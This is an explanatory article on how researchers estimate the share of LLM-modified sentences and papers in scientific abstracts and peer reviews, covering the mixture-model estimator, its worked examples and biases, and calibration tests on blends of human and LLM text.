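# Estimating how much of the text in scientific abstracts has been modified by language models

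## What the estimates count: sentences, abstracts and papers

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of existing writing and use them to generate new text. They reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and scientists soon began using ChatGPT and similar tools to correct, translate, rephrase and draft their papers. Authors often do not disclose this help, so several research groups have tried to estimate from the wording of papers alone how much of the scientific literature LLMs have written or altered.

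Most of these estimates come from abstracts, and they vary widely. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that LLMs had modified about 22% of sentences in computer science abstracts in September 2024. In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers in December 2025 were written with LLM assistance. The fields differ, and LLM use grew in the fifteen months between the two dates, but the first figure is also a share of sentences, while the second is a share of whole papers.

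### Why researchers study whole collections

A single abstract seldom holds enough evidence to show who or what wrote it, so none of this work depends on deciding that. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, which label individual texts as human-written or LLM-written. Neither detector flagged any of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed. When an LLM wrote a new abstract from the body of each paper, Pangram flagged about 97% of the results and GPTZero about 84%. When the same LLM only reworded the existing abstracts, the rates fell to 64% and 38%. An unflagged abstract is therefore weak evidence that the author worked without an LLM, at least when the LLM may only have reworded the text.

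Thousands of abstracts together are more informative. Liang and colleagues looked for the words that LLMs favour most strongly compared with human authors before ChatGPT, and the top four were "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal". All four were rare in computer science abstracts from 2010 to 2022, then surged from 2023.

Such a surge is visible across many abstracts but nearly useless for judging a single one. A word that occurs 100 times per million words appears about once in every 50 abstracts of 200 words. Most abstracts that an LLM has edited will not contain it, and some human authors have always used it, so the presence of "pivotal" in an abstract is not enough to show whether an LLM edited it. In a month's sample of 2,000 such abstracts, however, a rise from 25 to 100 occurrences per million words increases the count from about 10 to about 40, which rarely happens by chance.

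The surge does not by itself prove that LLMs supplied the words, because writing habits and the population of authors also change. Liang and colleagues accordingly say that their method detects statistical patterns consistent with LLM text and does not directly measure use. Still, ordinary drift does not easily explain why four unrelated words hardly changed in frequency for over a decade and then rose together within months of ChatGPT's release.

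### Where the text comes from

Researchers draw on a few large public collections. arXiv hosts preprints, which are manuscripts that authors post without waiting for peer review, in fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science. bioRxiv does the same for biology. The US National Library of Medicine maintains PubMed, a database of more than 37 million citations and abstracts from the biomedical and life-science literature. PubMed does not contain full articles, but in 2000 the library launched PubMed Central, a free archive of complete papers.

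Liang and colleagues collected 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, of which 861,253 came from arXiv, 205,094 from bioRxiv and 55,565 from 15 Nature portfolio journals. Holzwarth and colleagues used 1,194,287 PubMed Central papers from 2017 to 2025, all written in English and organized into introduction, methods, results and discussion, in that order.

Abstracts are popular because they are free to read even when the paper is not, have roughly the same length and purpose everywhere, and are available in bulk. arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview* lists three ways to get its metadata, including a ready-made download on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used that download to get the titles and abstracts of 124,461 papers in four fields. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a detection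 algorithm to all the abstracts in a collection of 2.1 million preprints.

Full texts are harder to use than abstracts. arXiv provides them as PDF or typesetting files, and a program must first extract the prose. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) omits the years 2010 to 2020 from one analysis because of the computation this extraction requires. Liang and colleagues left out the introductions of bioRxiv papers because they could not download the PDFs in bulk.

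Abstracts are convenient to study, but they are a small and atypical part of a paper. In Holzwarth and colleagues' sample, the median abstract has 248 words and the median paper 5,156, so the abstract is about a twentieth of the text. Liang and colleagues found more LLM-modified text in the abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions of computer science papers than in the sections on methods and experiments. They suggest that LLMs' skill at summarising may encourage scientists to use them for abstracts in particular.

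### What counts as LLM-modified

Authors use LLMs to different degrees. An author may ask the model only to correct spelling and grammar, or to rephrase a clumsy passage. Translating text from the author's own language replaces every word but keeps the ideas. Some authors write an outline and have the LLM turn it into paragraphs, and a few have it write everything.

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) built this range into an experiment on peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers. Their collection has five levels, from purely human reviews, through human reviews that an LLM polished, to reviews that an LLM produced from the paper and some instructions. It is hard to say who wrote the reviews at the middle level, where the LLM took a list of key points, averaging 163 words,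 from a human review and expanded it to an average of 679 words.

Lighter kinds of help seem to be more common. Saha and colleagues cite ChatGPT usage data in which nearly two thirds of writing-related interactions involved changing text the user had supplied. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, in which 28% had used an LLM to edit a paper, 8% to translate one and 8% to write a first draft. Any percentage for "LLM use" therefore depends heavily on how much help counts as use.

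Liang and colleagues call a sentence **LLM-modified** if an LLM wrote it or altered it substantially, beyond basic corrections of spelling and grammar. Their examples are summaries of existing writing and prose generated from an outline. The definition comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), in which an overlapping team introduced the estimation method and applied it to peer reviews.

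"Substantially" is vague, and in practice the method's training examples define it. To produce the examples of LLM text, the researchers had an LLM reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines, so drafting from an outline clearly counts as substantial modification. They also tested light editing by having an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts in each of five fields, which raised the estimated share of modified sentences by only about one percentage point. Rephrasing and translation fall somewhere between drafting and proofreading. A thorough rewording meets the definition, but it is less certain how fully the estimate captures it.

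Detectors can flag edits that Liang and colleagues' definition excludes. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that Pangram flagged 43% of human-written texts after the LLM Llama 2 had made "extremely minor" edits to them, and GPTZero flagged 65%. In Karr and colleagues' later test, GPTZero was less sensitive than Pangram, so what gets flagged also appears to depend on the version of the detector, the kind of text and the model that does the editing.

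Holzwarth and colleagues use a broader measure. They estimate the proportion of papers "written with some help of an LLM", which they describe as showing signs of LLM-assisted writing or editing. Lighter editing counts as long as it brings in the words LLMs favour, and help with one passage is enough to include the whole paper. A paper with one polished paragraph therefore counts the same as a paper drafted entirely by an LLM.

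Neither notion covers everything that scientists do with LLMs. *Return of the solo author* (2026), which re-estimates the share of modified text in Liang and colleagues' collection, cautions that this share measures surface changes to the text. It does not show how many authors have adopted LLMs, and it leaves out help with drafting or analysis that does not show in the wording. For example, a scientist who asks a chatbot to plan the argument but writes every sentence alone does not raise the estimate.

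### Sentence share and document share

The **sentence share**, α, is the estimated fraction of sentences in a collection that are LLM-modified. The **document share**, β, is the estimated fraction of abstracts or papers that an LLM had some part in writing. Liang and colleagues report α, and Holzwarth and colleagues report β.

A sentence share does not determine a document share. Suppose that 22% of the sentences in a collection are LLM-modified and that every abstract has eight sentences. If use is all-or-nothing, so that authors either hand over the entire abstract or leave the LLM alone, then 22% of abstracts contain modified sentences. Now suppose that the modified sentences are scattered independently, each sentence having a 22% chance whatever happens to its neighbours. An abstract escapes only if all eight of its sentences do, which has a probability of 0.78⁸, or about 14%. The share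 of abstracts with at least one modified sentence is then

1 − 0.78⁸ ≈ 86%.

The same 22% is compatible with either answer, and with others. If every author who uses an LLM lets it modify half of the abstract, the document share is 44%. Even 100% is possible, since 22% of eight sentences is 1.76, enough for every abstract to have one or two. For abstracts of equal length the general relation is

α = β × m,

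where m is the average fraction of sentences modified in those abstracts that have any. All-or-nothing use means m = 1, and independent scattering in the example means m ≈ 0.25, or about two sentences out of eight. Without knowledge of m, nobody can turn one share into the other. The conversion also assumes a single standard for what counts as help. If the document share includes lighter edits than the sentence share does, β can be higher still.

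A 200-sentence paper is also much more likely than an eight-sentence abstract to contain at least one sentence modified by an LLM. If 1% of sentences were modified, independently of one another, 87% of such papers would contain at least one.

For December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the document share at 54% for complete methods sections and 32% for random 255-word excerpts from them. The median methods section has 1,270 words, or about five excerpts. If LLM use in each excerpt were independent of the others, a 32% chance per excerpt would give 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85%, for the section. If authors used an LLM for all of a section or none of it, the figure for the section would stay at 32%. The 54% estimate lies between the two, which suggests that LLM help is clustered within sections but usually doesn't cover a whole section. The comparison is rough, because the tell-tale words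 have less room to appear in a short excerpt.

A sentence share measured from abstracts is likely to be too high for the whole paper, because LLM-modified sentences are more common in abstracts than in methods sections. A document share measured from abstracts is too low, because it misses papers whose authors used an LLM only in the body. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate a document share of 68% for abstracts in December 2025, well below their figure for full papers.

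Two studies of PubMed Central show how much the sentence share and the document share can differ within one archive. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, estimated the sentence share in more than two million full texts. By 2024 it had reached 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated a document share of 52% for full papers in 2024. The samples and methods differ, so neither estimate is a strict check on the other, but they are compatible if LLMs modified about a third of the sentences in the papers where authors used them.

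### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached these quantities in four ways. A mixture model treats a collection of texts as a blend of human and LLM writing, and estimates the proportion of each that best accounts for the words in it. Studies of excess vocabulary measure how much more often the words that LLMs favour appear than earlier trends would predict. Detectors label each text separately, and researchers count the labels. In surveys, scientists report their own use of LLMs, so the percentages refer to people rather than texts.

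Studies that use the same estimator can describe its result in different units. Liang and colleagues define α as a fraction of documents, note that their model works with either documents or sentences, and use sentences for their main results. Elazar and Antoniak applied the same estimator to arXiv abstracts and describe the result as a proportion of LLM-generated papers. For computer science papers from 2025, excluding reviews, surveys and position papers, they obtained 18.9% with the mixture model and 23.3% with Pangram. The Pangram figure is the share of abstracts that were flagged. Whether the mixture model's figure is comparable depends on m, how evenly LLM text is spread among the abstracts, which neither method measures.

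## How the mixture model estimates the share of modified sentences

The mixture model compares a corpus with two sets of reference texts, one written by people and the other by an LLM. Researchers count how often words occur in each reference set, then calculate how probable each sentence of the corpus would be if a human or an LLM had written it. They estimate α, the share of modified sentences, by choosing the value that makes the whole corpus most probable. Three studies have used this method. After the 2024 study of peer reviews, *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the model to papers posted up to February 2024, and the 2025 study extended that analysis to September.

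### The calculation with one word

Let p be the share of human sentences that contain a certain word, q the share of LLM sentences that contain it, and f the share in the corpus under study. If a fraction α of the corpus comes from the LLM, then

f = (1 − α)p + αq,

and solving for α gives

α = (f − p) / (q − p).

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of LLM sentences and 1.8% of sentences in the corpus. The corpus exceeds the human rate by 0.8 percentage points. Text written entirely by the LLM would exceed it by 4 points, so α, the share of modified sentences, is 0.8/4, or 20%.

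Calculating the share of LLM text from the rise in a word's frequency also requires knowing q. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, Liang and colleagues found that a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable". Using all adjectives, they estimated that α was 10.6% for those reviews. By the one-word formula, both increases are consistent with 10.6% if an LLM uses "meticulous" about 320 times as often as human reviewers do, and "commendable" about 84 times as often.

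An estimate based on one word is unreliable. With a sample of 10,000 sentences, sampling error alone would give the 20% estimate in the example a margin of about 6.5 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence. Changes in human writing can also distort the estimate. If people began to use the word in 1.2% of their sentences instead of 1%, the formula would give an estimate of 5% LLM text for a corpus that contained none. Using many words reduces the sampling error and makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in how often people use any one word.

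### Probabilities for whole sentences

To use many words at once, the model reduces each sentence to the set of words it contains. "The model plays a pivotal role in the analysis" becomes the set {a, analysis, in, model, pivotal, plays, role, the}. The set ignores word order and includes "the" only once, although it occurs twice in the sentence.

Each word t in the chosen vocabulary has its own rates, p_t and q_t, which come from simple counting. If 50 of 5,000 human reference sentences contain "pivotal", its p is 1%. The probability that a human sentence would contain exactly the vocabulary words found in sentence x is then

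P(x) = (product of p_t over the words in x) × (product of 1 − p_t over the words not in x).

Q(x), the probability for an LLM sentence, has the same form with q_t in place of p_t. Absent words also count as evidence. Because "pivotal" is rare, a sentence without it is only slightly more likely to be human than one chosen at random.

If a word never occurs in the human reference texts, its p is zero, and so is P(x) for every sentence that contains it. One such word would then make the model attribute the whole sentence to an LLM with certainty. An implementation has to prevent this, for example by leaving out very rare words or adding a small constant to each count.

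A corpus in which a fraction α of sentences comes from the LLM produces sentence x with probability

(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x).

This is the mixture equation. It has the same form as the one-word equation, but whole sentences have replaced the single word.

A vocabulary of two words is enough to show how the estimate works. Suppose word A occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences, and word B occurs in 4% of human sentences and 10% of LLM sentences. A sentence can be one of four types, depending on which of the two words it contains. The last column of the table gives the expected number of each type, rounded, in a corpus of 10,000 sentences if α were 20%.

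| Words present | P (human) | Q (LLM) | Q ÷ P | Sentences in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.04% | 85.50% | 0.90 | 9,313 |
| A only | 0.96% | 4.50% | 4.7 | 167 |
| B only | 3.96% | 9.50% | 2.4 | 507 |
| Both | 0.04% | 0.50% | 12.5 | 13 |

For example, P for "A only" is the chance that a human sentence contains A multiplied by the chance that it lacks B, or 0.01 × 0.96.

Now suppose that a researcher has the four counts and the reference rates but does not know α. For any candidate value, the mixture equation gives the probability of each sentence, and multiplying these over all 10,000 sentences gives the probability of the corpus. That product is far too small to handle conveniently, so the researcher adds up logarithms instead, which leaves the best value of α unchanged. The sum is the log-likelihood:

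L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is the i-th sentence of the corpus. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of α between 0 and 1 that makes L largest.

With the counts in the table and natural logarithms, L exceeds its value at α = 0 by 34.8 at α = 10%, 44.0 at 20%, 36.7 at 30% and 17.4 at 40%. It peaks at 20%, the share used to construct the corpus. The difference of 9.2 between 10% and 20% means that the observed counts are nearly 10,000 times as probable at α = 20% as at 10%. With only one word in the vocabulary, the same procedure estimates α as (f − p)/(q − p), limited to the range 0 to 1.

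The mixture model estimates the share of LLM sentences without classifying each one. At α = 20%, the probability that a sentence came from the LLM is 76% if it contains both words, 54% if it contains only A, 37% if it contains only B and 18% if it contains neither. These probabilities average 20% over all 10,000 sentences. Labelling each sentence with its more probable source would count only the 180 sentences that contain A as LLM text, giving an estimate of 1.8%. Most LLM sentences in this example contain neither word, so counting labels misses them, but the mixture model estimates their number from the sentences that do contain A or B.

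### Why there is a single best value

For any one sentence, (1 − α)P + αQ is a straight line in α. The logarithm of a sloping straight line is a curve that bends downward everywhere, and a sum of such curves bends downward too. The second derivative of the log-likelihood confirms this:

L″(α) = −Σ [Q(xᵢ) − P(xᵢ)]² / [(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]².

Every term in the sum is a square, so L″ is never positive, which means that L is concave. A concave curve cannot have separate peaks, so a program can start from any value of α and move uphill without stopping at a lower peak. The program searches over only one number, and counting the words takes little computation.

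The peak is unique as long as at least one sentence in the corpus has different values of P and Q. If LLMs used every word at exactly the human rate, P and Q would be equal for all sentences, and α would cancel out of the mixture equation. L would then be a horizontal line, so every share from 0 to 100% would fit equally well and α would not be identifiable. If P and Q differ only slightly, α is identifiable in principle, but the curve is nearly flat and the estimate is imprecise.

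The reference texts are also necessary because α cannot be identified from the corpus alone. In the one-word example, an observed rate of 1.8% fits α = 20% if q is 5%, but it fits α = 40% equally well if q is 3%. The researchers therefore fix p and q from texts of known origin, which leaves α as the only unknown.

Some researchers have extended the approach to several LLMs. *Beyond Via* (2026) works with the ratio of a word's observed frequency to the frequency predicted for human text. With a single LLM, the one-word equation gives this ratio as

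f/p = (1 − α) + α(q/p).

*Beyond Via* replaces the last term with a sum that includes a separate share for each combination of model and prompt. Each word provides only one equation, so solving for several shares requires many words. The models must also differ in their word preferences, because if two LLMs favoured the same words to the same degree, the method could estimate only their combined share.

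### Precision from many words and many sentences

The estimate becomes more precise as the vocabulary includes more informative words. With 10,000 sentences, α = 20% and word A alone, the 95% range is about ±6.5 percentage points. Adding word B narrows it to about ±4.9 points. Ten independent words with the same rates as A would narrow it to about ±2.2 points.

Weaker words help too, if there are enough of them. A word that occurs in 1% of human sentences and 1.2% of LLM sentences provides almost no information by itself, but about 230 such words provide as much as one word with rates of 1% and 5%. LLMs use many of the thousands of words in a full English vocabulary slightly more or less often than people do. A larger vocabulary cannot remove sampling error, however. Even if the source of every sentence were obvious, the share of LLM sentences in a random sample of 10,000 would differ somewhat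 from the share in the whole literature, and this alone gives a range of about 0.8 percentage points on either side.

More sentences also reduce the error. In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that shrinks in proportion to one divided by the square root of the number of sentences, so four times as many sentences halve the limit. The proof assumes that P and Q are known exactly and differ by some minimum proportion for every possible sentence. It shows how quickly the error shrinks, but the limit is too loose to indicate the error's size. For the two-word example with 10,000 sentences, the limit is about 1,700 percentage points at 95% confidence. The assumption that P and Q are exact matters more in practice, because a larger corpus does not correct reference texts that misrepresent how people or LLMs write.

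The estimate is very unstable for a single abstract. With the two-word vocabulary and an abstract of eight sentences, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0% if neither word occurs, 62% if one sentence contains B, and 100% if one contains A instead. A larger vocabulary makes these jumps smaller but does not remove them.

Some studies nevertheless calculate α for individual abstracts as an intermediate step. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) do this for 565,602 publications and classify an abstract as AI-assisted if its α is at least 10%. They then compare groups among 71,133 authors. Many of the labels are probably wrong, but averages over thousands of authors can still reveal differences between the groups, provided that the errors do not differ between them.

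### When words do not occur independently

Multiplying the word rates assumes that, among sentences from the same source, the presence of one word does not change the chance of finding another. Real sentences violate this assumption because some words belong to fixed phrases and others occur together because they concern the same topic. Longer sentences also have more room for every word, so finding one word makes a long sentence, and therefore other words, more likely.

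The model treats each word as a separate clue, so it counts some evidence more than once. Suppose the vocabulary consists of two words that always occur together, in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences. Seeing the pair should raise the odds that an LLM wrote the sentence by a factor of 5. The model multiplies the ratios for the two words and raises the odds by a factor of 25.

This can bias α as well as exaggerate the evidence from individual sentences. Because the model treats words as independent, it predicts that the pair will appear in only 0.01% of human sentences (1% of 1%). The pair actually appears in 1% of them, and the model accounts for part of the surplus by attributing some sentences to an LLM. On purely human text, it therefore estimates α at 8.5% instead of zero.

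The error reverses when the LLM wrote all of the text. In that case, 95% of sentences contain neither word, while the model predicts about 90%. The extra sentences without either word count as evidence of human writing, so the estimate of α is only 59%. When the true share is 20%, the two tendencies almost cancel and the estimate is 18.6%.

Liang and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern for real text. Their method overestimates α when the share of LLM text is low and underestimates it when the share is high. Dependence between words is therefore one plausible cause, though imperfect reference texts could also contribute. The errors in their tests were much smaller than in this extreme example, below 3.5 percentage points for shares between 0 and 25%. Other patterns of dependence can produce different errors, so the example can't be used to correct estimates in general. The independence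 assumption simplifies the calculation of P and Q, but the error it introduces has to be measured on real sentences.

### Making the LLM reference text

Human reference text is easy to find, because any paper published before ChatGPT is almost certainly suitable. Researchers have to generate the LLM reference text, and how they do so determines q.

For the study of peer reviews, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the text of each paper and asked it to write a review with the usual headings. They used the June 2023 version, which was available when reviewers were assessing papers for the conferences studied. The same approach works badly for papers because an LLM that receives only a title or a few keywords has no results to report. It invents them, and the invented text may differ from a real paper in content as well as style.

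Liang and colleagues used two prompts to generate text with GPT-3.5 from paragraphs that predate ChatGPT. The first asked the model to identify the kind of text, such as introduction, methods or results, and reduce the paragraph to bullet points. The second asked for "a fully fleshed-out text" based on those points. They chose GPT-3.5 because it was free and so likely to reflect a wide range of users.

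The outline keeps the content of each LLM paragraph close to that of a human one, so a topic word such as "graph" occurs at about the same rate in both sets of reference texts. A word with equal p and q contributes the same factor to P and Q and has no effect on the estimate. The words that do affect it are mainly those that the LLM uses more or less often than people do when expressing the same ideas. Without the outline, the human texts might include many papers about graph theory and the LLM texts few. "Graph" would then have a higher p than q and count as evidence of human writing. If graph theory later became less popular, the estimate of α would rise even if nobody used an LLM.

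The match is imperfect because an outline omits details and the LLM may add general remarks to fill out the paragraph. The procedure also imitates only one use of LLMs, drafting from an outline, and other prompts or models would give different values of q. Lighter editing can count in part. For example, if rewording by an LLM raises a word's rate from 1% to 3%, and the reference value of q is 5%, the one-word formula counts two reworded sentences as one LLM-modified sentence.

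### Which words to count

In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues used only adjectives, because they gave more stable results than adverbs, verbs, nouns or all words together. They also removed technical terms that authors had listed as keywords. Adjectives such as "commendable" and "innovative" express a reviewer's style and judgement, and depend less on the subject of the paper than nouns do.

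The estimate of α depended considerably on which kind of words the model used. For reviews submitted to EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, it was 16.9% with adjectives, 11.7% with adverbs, 20.6% with verbs and 25.5% with nouns. The 95% confidence intervals extended at most 0.6 percentage points on either side, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. If the model described the reviews perfectly, every sufficiently informative vocabulary would give about the same estimate. The spread suggests that p and q fit these reviews better for some kinds of words than for others. All four estimates were still well above those for reviews written before ChatGPT.

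For scientific papers, Liang and colleagues switched to the full vocabulary. Adjectives, adverbs and verbs had each performed well in their tests, so there was little reason to prefer one of them, and using every word avoided a choice that could bias the result. The full vocabulary also produced narrower confidence intervals, as expected if many weak words each add some information. The two-stage generation may partly explain why the full vocabulary worked better for papers than for reviews, because matching the content limits the influence of nouns and technical terms.

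### Separate models for fields and sections

Liang and colleagues measured word rates in texts from 2020. They fitted separate models to abstracts and introductions within each major field, and the fields were broad categories such as computer science, mathematics and physics.

If all fields shared one model, differences in human word use between fields would distort the estimates of LLM use. Suppose that human authors use a word in 1% of sentences in one field and 2% in another, that LLMs use it in 5% of sentences in both, and that the two fields supply equal amounts of reference text. The pooled human rate is 1.5%. In the second field, purely human text would give an estimate of (2 − 1.5)/(5 − 1.5), or 14%. In the first field, even a corpus with 10% LLM text would contain the word in only 1.4% of sentences, which is below the pooled rate, so the estimate would be zero. With a separate value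 of p for each field, both estimates are correct.

The same reasoning applies to sections. An abstract summarises a whole paper in a few sentences, while an introduction describes earlier work and explains the problem, so human authors use different words in them. Differences between countries may also matter. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates α twice for each combination of country and field, once with pooled word rates and once with rates from that group alone. It does this for publications from both 2021 and 2025. Because the 2021 publications came out before ChatGPT, a substantial α for that year suggests that the reference rates do not suit the group.

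Separate models need enough reference text for each group, which takes effort to generate, so some researchers borrow word rates. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses rates that Liang and colleagues published for computer science abstracts and applies the method to both papers and peer reviews. Liu and colleagues applied rates from bioRxiv to the full texts of biomedical papers in PubMed Central, citing the overlap between the disciplines. Those rates probably describe abstracts, since Liang and colleagues analysed only the abstracts of bioRxiv papers. Ordinary differences in wording between an abstract and the rest of a paper could therefore raise or lower Liu and colleagues' estimates.

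## Tests on text of known composition

Researchers can't check an estimate of α directly for a real collection of papers, because nobody knows the true share of LLM-modified sentences. They can, however, test the mixture model by adding LLM text in a known proportion to text that people wrote before ChatGPT, then seeing how closely the model recovers that proportion.

### Building the blends

The most detailed tests come from Liang and colleagues' 2024 study of peer reviews. They estimated human word rates from about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, and LLM word rates from reviews that GPT-4 wrote from the text of papers. They then tested the method on reviews from ICLR 2023, which were finished before ChatGPT's release.

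The researchers tested true LLM shares from 0 to 25%, in steps of 2.5 percentage points. For each share, they drew human and LLM text at random in the required proportion, pooled it and ran the estimator on the result. A blend with a true share of 10% has ten LLM sentences for every 90 human ones. None of the test text had been used to set the word rates, so the estimator could not do well simply by fitting the quirks of sentences already counted.

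Liang and colleagues then repeated the exercise with reviews from two other conferences, NeurIPS 2022 (machine learning) and CoRL 2022 (robotics), but kept the word rates from ICLR. This tested whether the reference rates suit a new collection, as anyone who applies the method to one has to assume.

### A calibration line for peer reviews

For ICLR 2023, the model estimated 1.6% when the true share was 0%, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%. No error for ICLR exceeded 1.8 percentage points. The largest error was 1.9 points for NeurIPS and 2.4 for CoRL, so the model was only slightly less accurate on neighbouring conferences.

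The ICLR estimates lie almost on a straight line. Its slope, taken from the two endpoints, is (23.3 − 1.6)/25, or about 0.87, which gives

estimate ≈ 1.6% + 0.87 × true share.

This line passes within 0.3 points of all the estimates in between. It can therefore be used in reverse, to correct an estimate for real reviews. For ICLR 2024, the first round of ICLR reviewing after ChatGPT's release, the model estimated 10.6%, and the corrected figure is

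(10.6 − 1.6)/0.868 ≈ 10.4%.

The correction is tiny because the model's estimates happen to be accurate at a true share of about 12%, where they switch from too high to too low. The correction is larger further from that point. For CoRL 2023, the line through the CoRL endpoints reduces the estimate from 6.5% to 4.9%.

A simpler correction is to subtract the false-positive level, the share that the model estimates for purely human text. For ICLR 2024 that would give 9.0%, which is too low, because subtraction is exact only if the line relating estimated to true shares has a slope of 1. In their 2025 study of papers, Liang and colleagues use subtraction to lower their estimate for computer science abstracts from 22.5% to about 19%. Their model also underestimates high shares, so 19% is probably a little low.

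Calibration removes only the errors that also occur in the blends. In their peer-review study, Liang and colleagues ran both the blends and the ICLR 2024 estimate with four different vocabularies, which makes it possible to check how much error remains. The last column of this table shows each vocabulary's estimate after the endpoint correction.

| Vocabulary | Estimate at 0% | Estimate at 25% | ICLR 2024, uncorrected | ICLR 2024, corrected |
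|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1.6% | 23.3% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Adverbs | 1.3% | 19.9% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Verbs | 2.4% | 24.9% | 13.5% | 12.3% |
| Nouns | 2.4% | 20.2% | 12.5% | 14.2% |

The corrected figures from adjectives and adverbs agree, but those from verbs and nouns are still higher. All four would agree if the blends imitated the 2024 reviews perfectly, so the real reviews differ from the blends in some way that affects some kinds of words more than others, perhaps in their topics or in how reviewers used LLMs. The estimate therefore remains uncertain by a few points even after the model has passed its test.

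### Why the errors change sign

The one-word formula shows how a model can overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones. Let p and q be the rates in the reference texts, as before, and let p′ and q′ be the actual rates in the human and LLM parts of the blend. The blend then contains the word at the rate (1 − α)p′ + αq′, and the formula returns

estimate = (p′ − p)/(q − p) + α × (q′ − p′)/(q − p).

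This is a straight line in α. Its value at α = 0 depends on how much human use of the word differs between the blend and the reference texts, and its slope depends on whether the gap between human and LLM use is equally wide in both.

Small mismatches can produce a line very close to the one for ICLR. Suppose the reference rates are 1% for human sentences and 5% for LLM sentences, but the rates in the blend are 1.06% and 4.54%. The estimate then starts at 1.5% and rises with a slope of 0.87.

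Dependence between words can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of two words that always occur together. Tests on the blends cannot distinguish this cause from mismatched rates.

The pattern is common but not universal. For reviews from Nature portfolio journals, with word rates learned from the same journals, the estimates were about 0.9 points too high at every share from 0 to 25%. When Liang and colleagues used whole ICLR reviews instead of sentences as the unit, the model overestimated throughout, by 0.5 points at 0% and 1.7 points at 25%. A calibration line therefore applies to only one combination of corpus, vocabulary and unit, and there is no general correction for other studies.

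### Abstracts and introductions

For scientific papers, Liang and colleagues made the test harder by leaving more time between the reference texts and the test texts. They learned the word rates from papers written in 2020 and tested them on 3,000 papers from 1 January to 29 November 2022. The true shares again ran from 0 to 25%, this time in steps of 5 points, and each blend contained 30,000 sentences.

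The tests covered abstracts from seven collections and introductions from six. All errors were below 3.5 percentage points, whether the model used the full vocabulary or only adjectives, adverbs or verbs. An error of 3.5 points would matter little for an estimate of 22%, but it would be more than 40% of an estimate of 8%. The tests therefore support the claim that LLMs modified a substantial share of computer science abstracts more strongly than they support the exact figure for a field where use was low.

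Papers posted just before ChatGPT's release provide another check, since almost none of their text should have been modified by language models. The estimates for November 2022 were 2.4% for computer science abstracts, 2.5% for mathematics and 3.4% for the Nature portfolio, which is consistent with the false-positive levels in the blends.

The test texts were one to two years newer than the reference texts. The study applied the same 2020 word rates to papers from as late as September 2024, almost four years later. Tests on blends made from 2022 papers cannot measure how much human word use changed after 2022.

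### Other prompts, other models and lighter help

In the basic test, the LLM text in the blends comes from the same model and prompt as the reference text. Real reviewers choose their own models and prompts, so Liang and colleagues varied the LLM text in the blends in several ways.

The first test replaced the original prompt, which asked for a review under three headings, with a much longer one that gave detailed guidance on how to discuss strengths, weaknesses and suggestions. The second test imitated a reviewer who writes notes and has an LLM turn them into prose. An LLM reduced human reviews to outlines, then expanded the outlines into full reviews. The third test replaced the GPT-4 reference text with text from GPT-3.5, an older model, but kept GPT-4 text in the blends.

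| LLM text in the blend | ICLR at 0% | ICLR at 10% | ICLR at 25% | CoRL at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt and model as the reference | 1.6% | 10.5% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| Different prompt | 1.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Expanded from outlines | 1.6% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4, with a GPT-3.5 reference | 3.6% | 14.7% | 28.9% | 26.4% |

The new prompt and the outlines made the model underestimate high shares more, by up to 4.5 points. They made almost no difference for shares near 10%. If the calibration line came from either of these tests, the corrected figure for ICLR 2024 would be 10.9% or 10.7% instead of 10.4%.

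Using the wrong model had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. With the GPT-3.5 reference, estimates for GPT-4 text were too high at every share, by up to 5.4 points in the NeurIPS blends. The same reference gave 12.1% for a blend with 10% GPT-3.5 text and 14.7% for one with 10% GPT-4 text. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 used many of the words that distinguish GPT-3.5 from human reviewers even more often than GPT-3.5 did.

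This also affects the estimates for real reviews. The GPT-3.5 reference gives 16.3% for ICLR 2024, compared with 10.6% from the GPT-4 reference. Using the blends to correct the 16.3% figure gives about 11.6% if reviewers used GPT-4 and about 15.1% if they used GPT-3.5. Liang and colleagues describe the results from the two references as consistent, which is fair for the trend, since both show a steep rise after ChatGPT's release. But estimating the actual share requires knowing which model the reviewers used.

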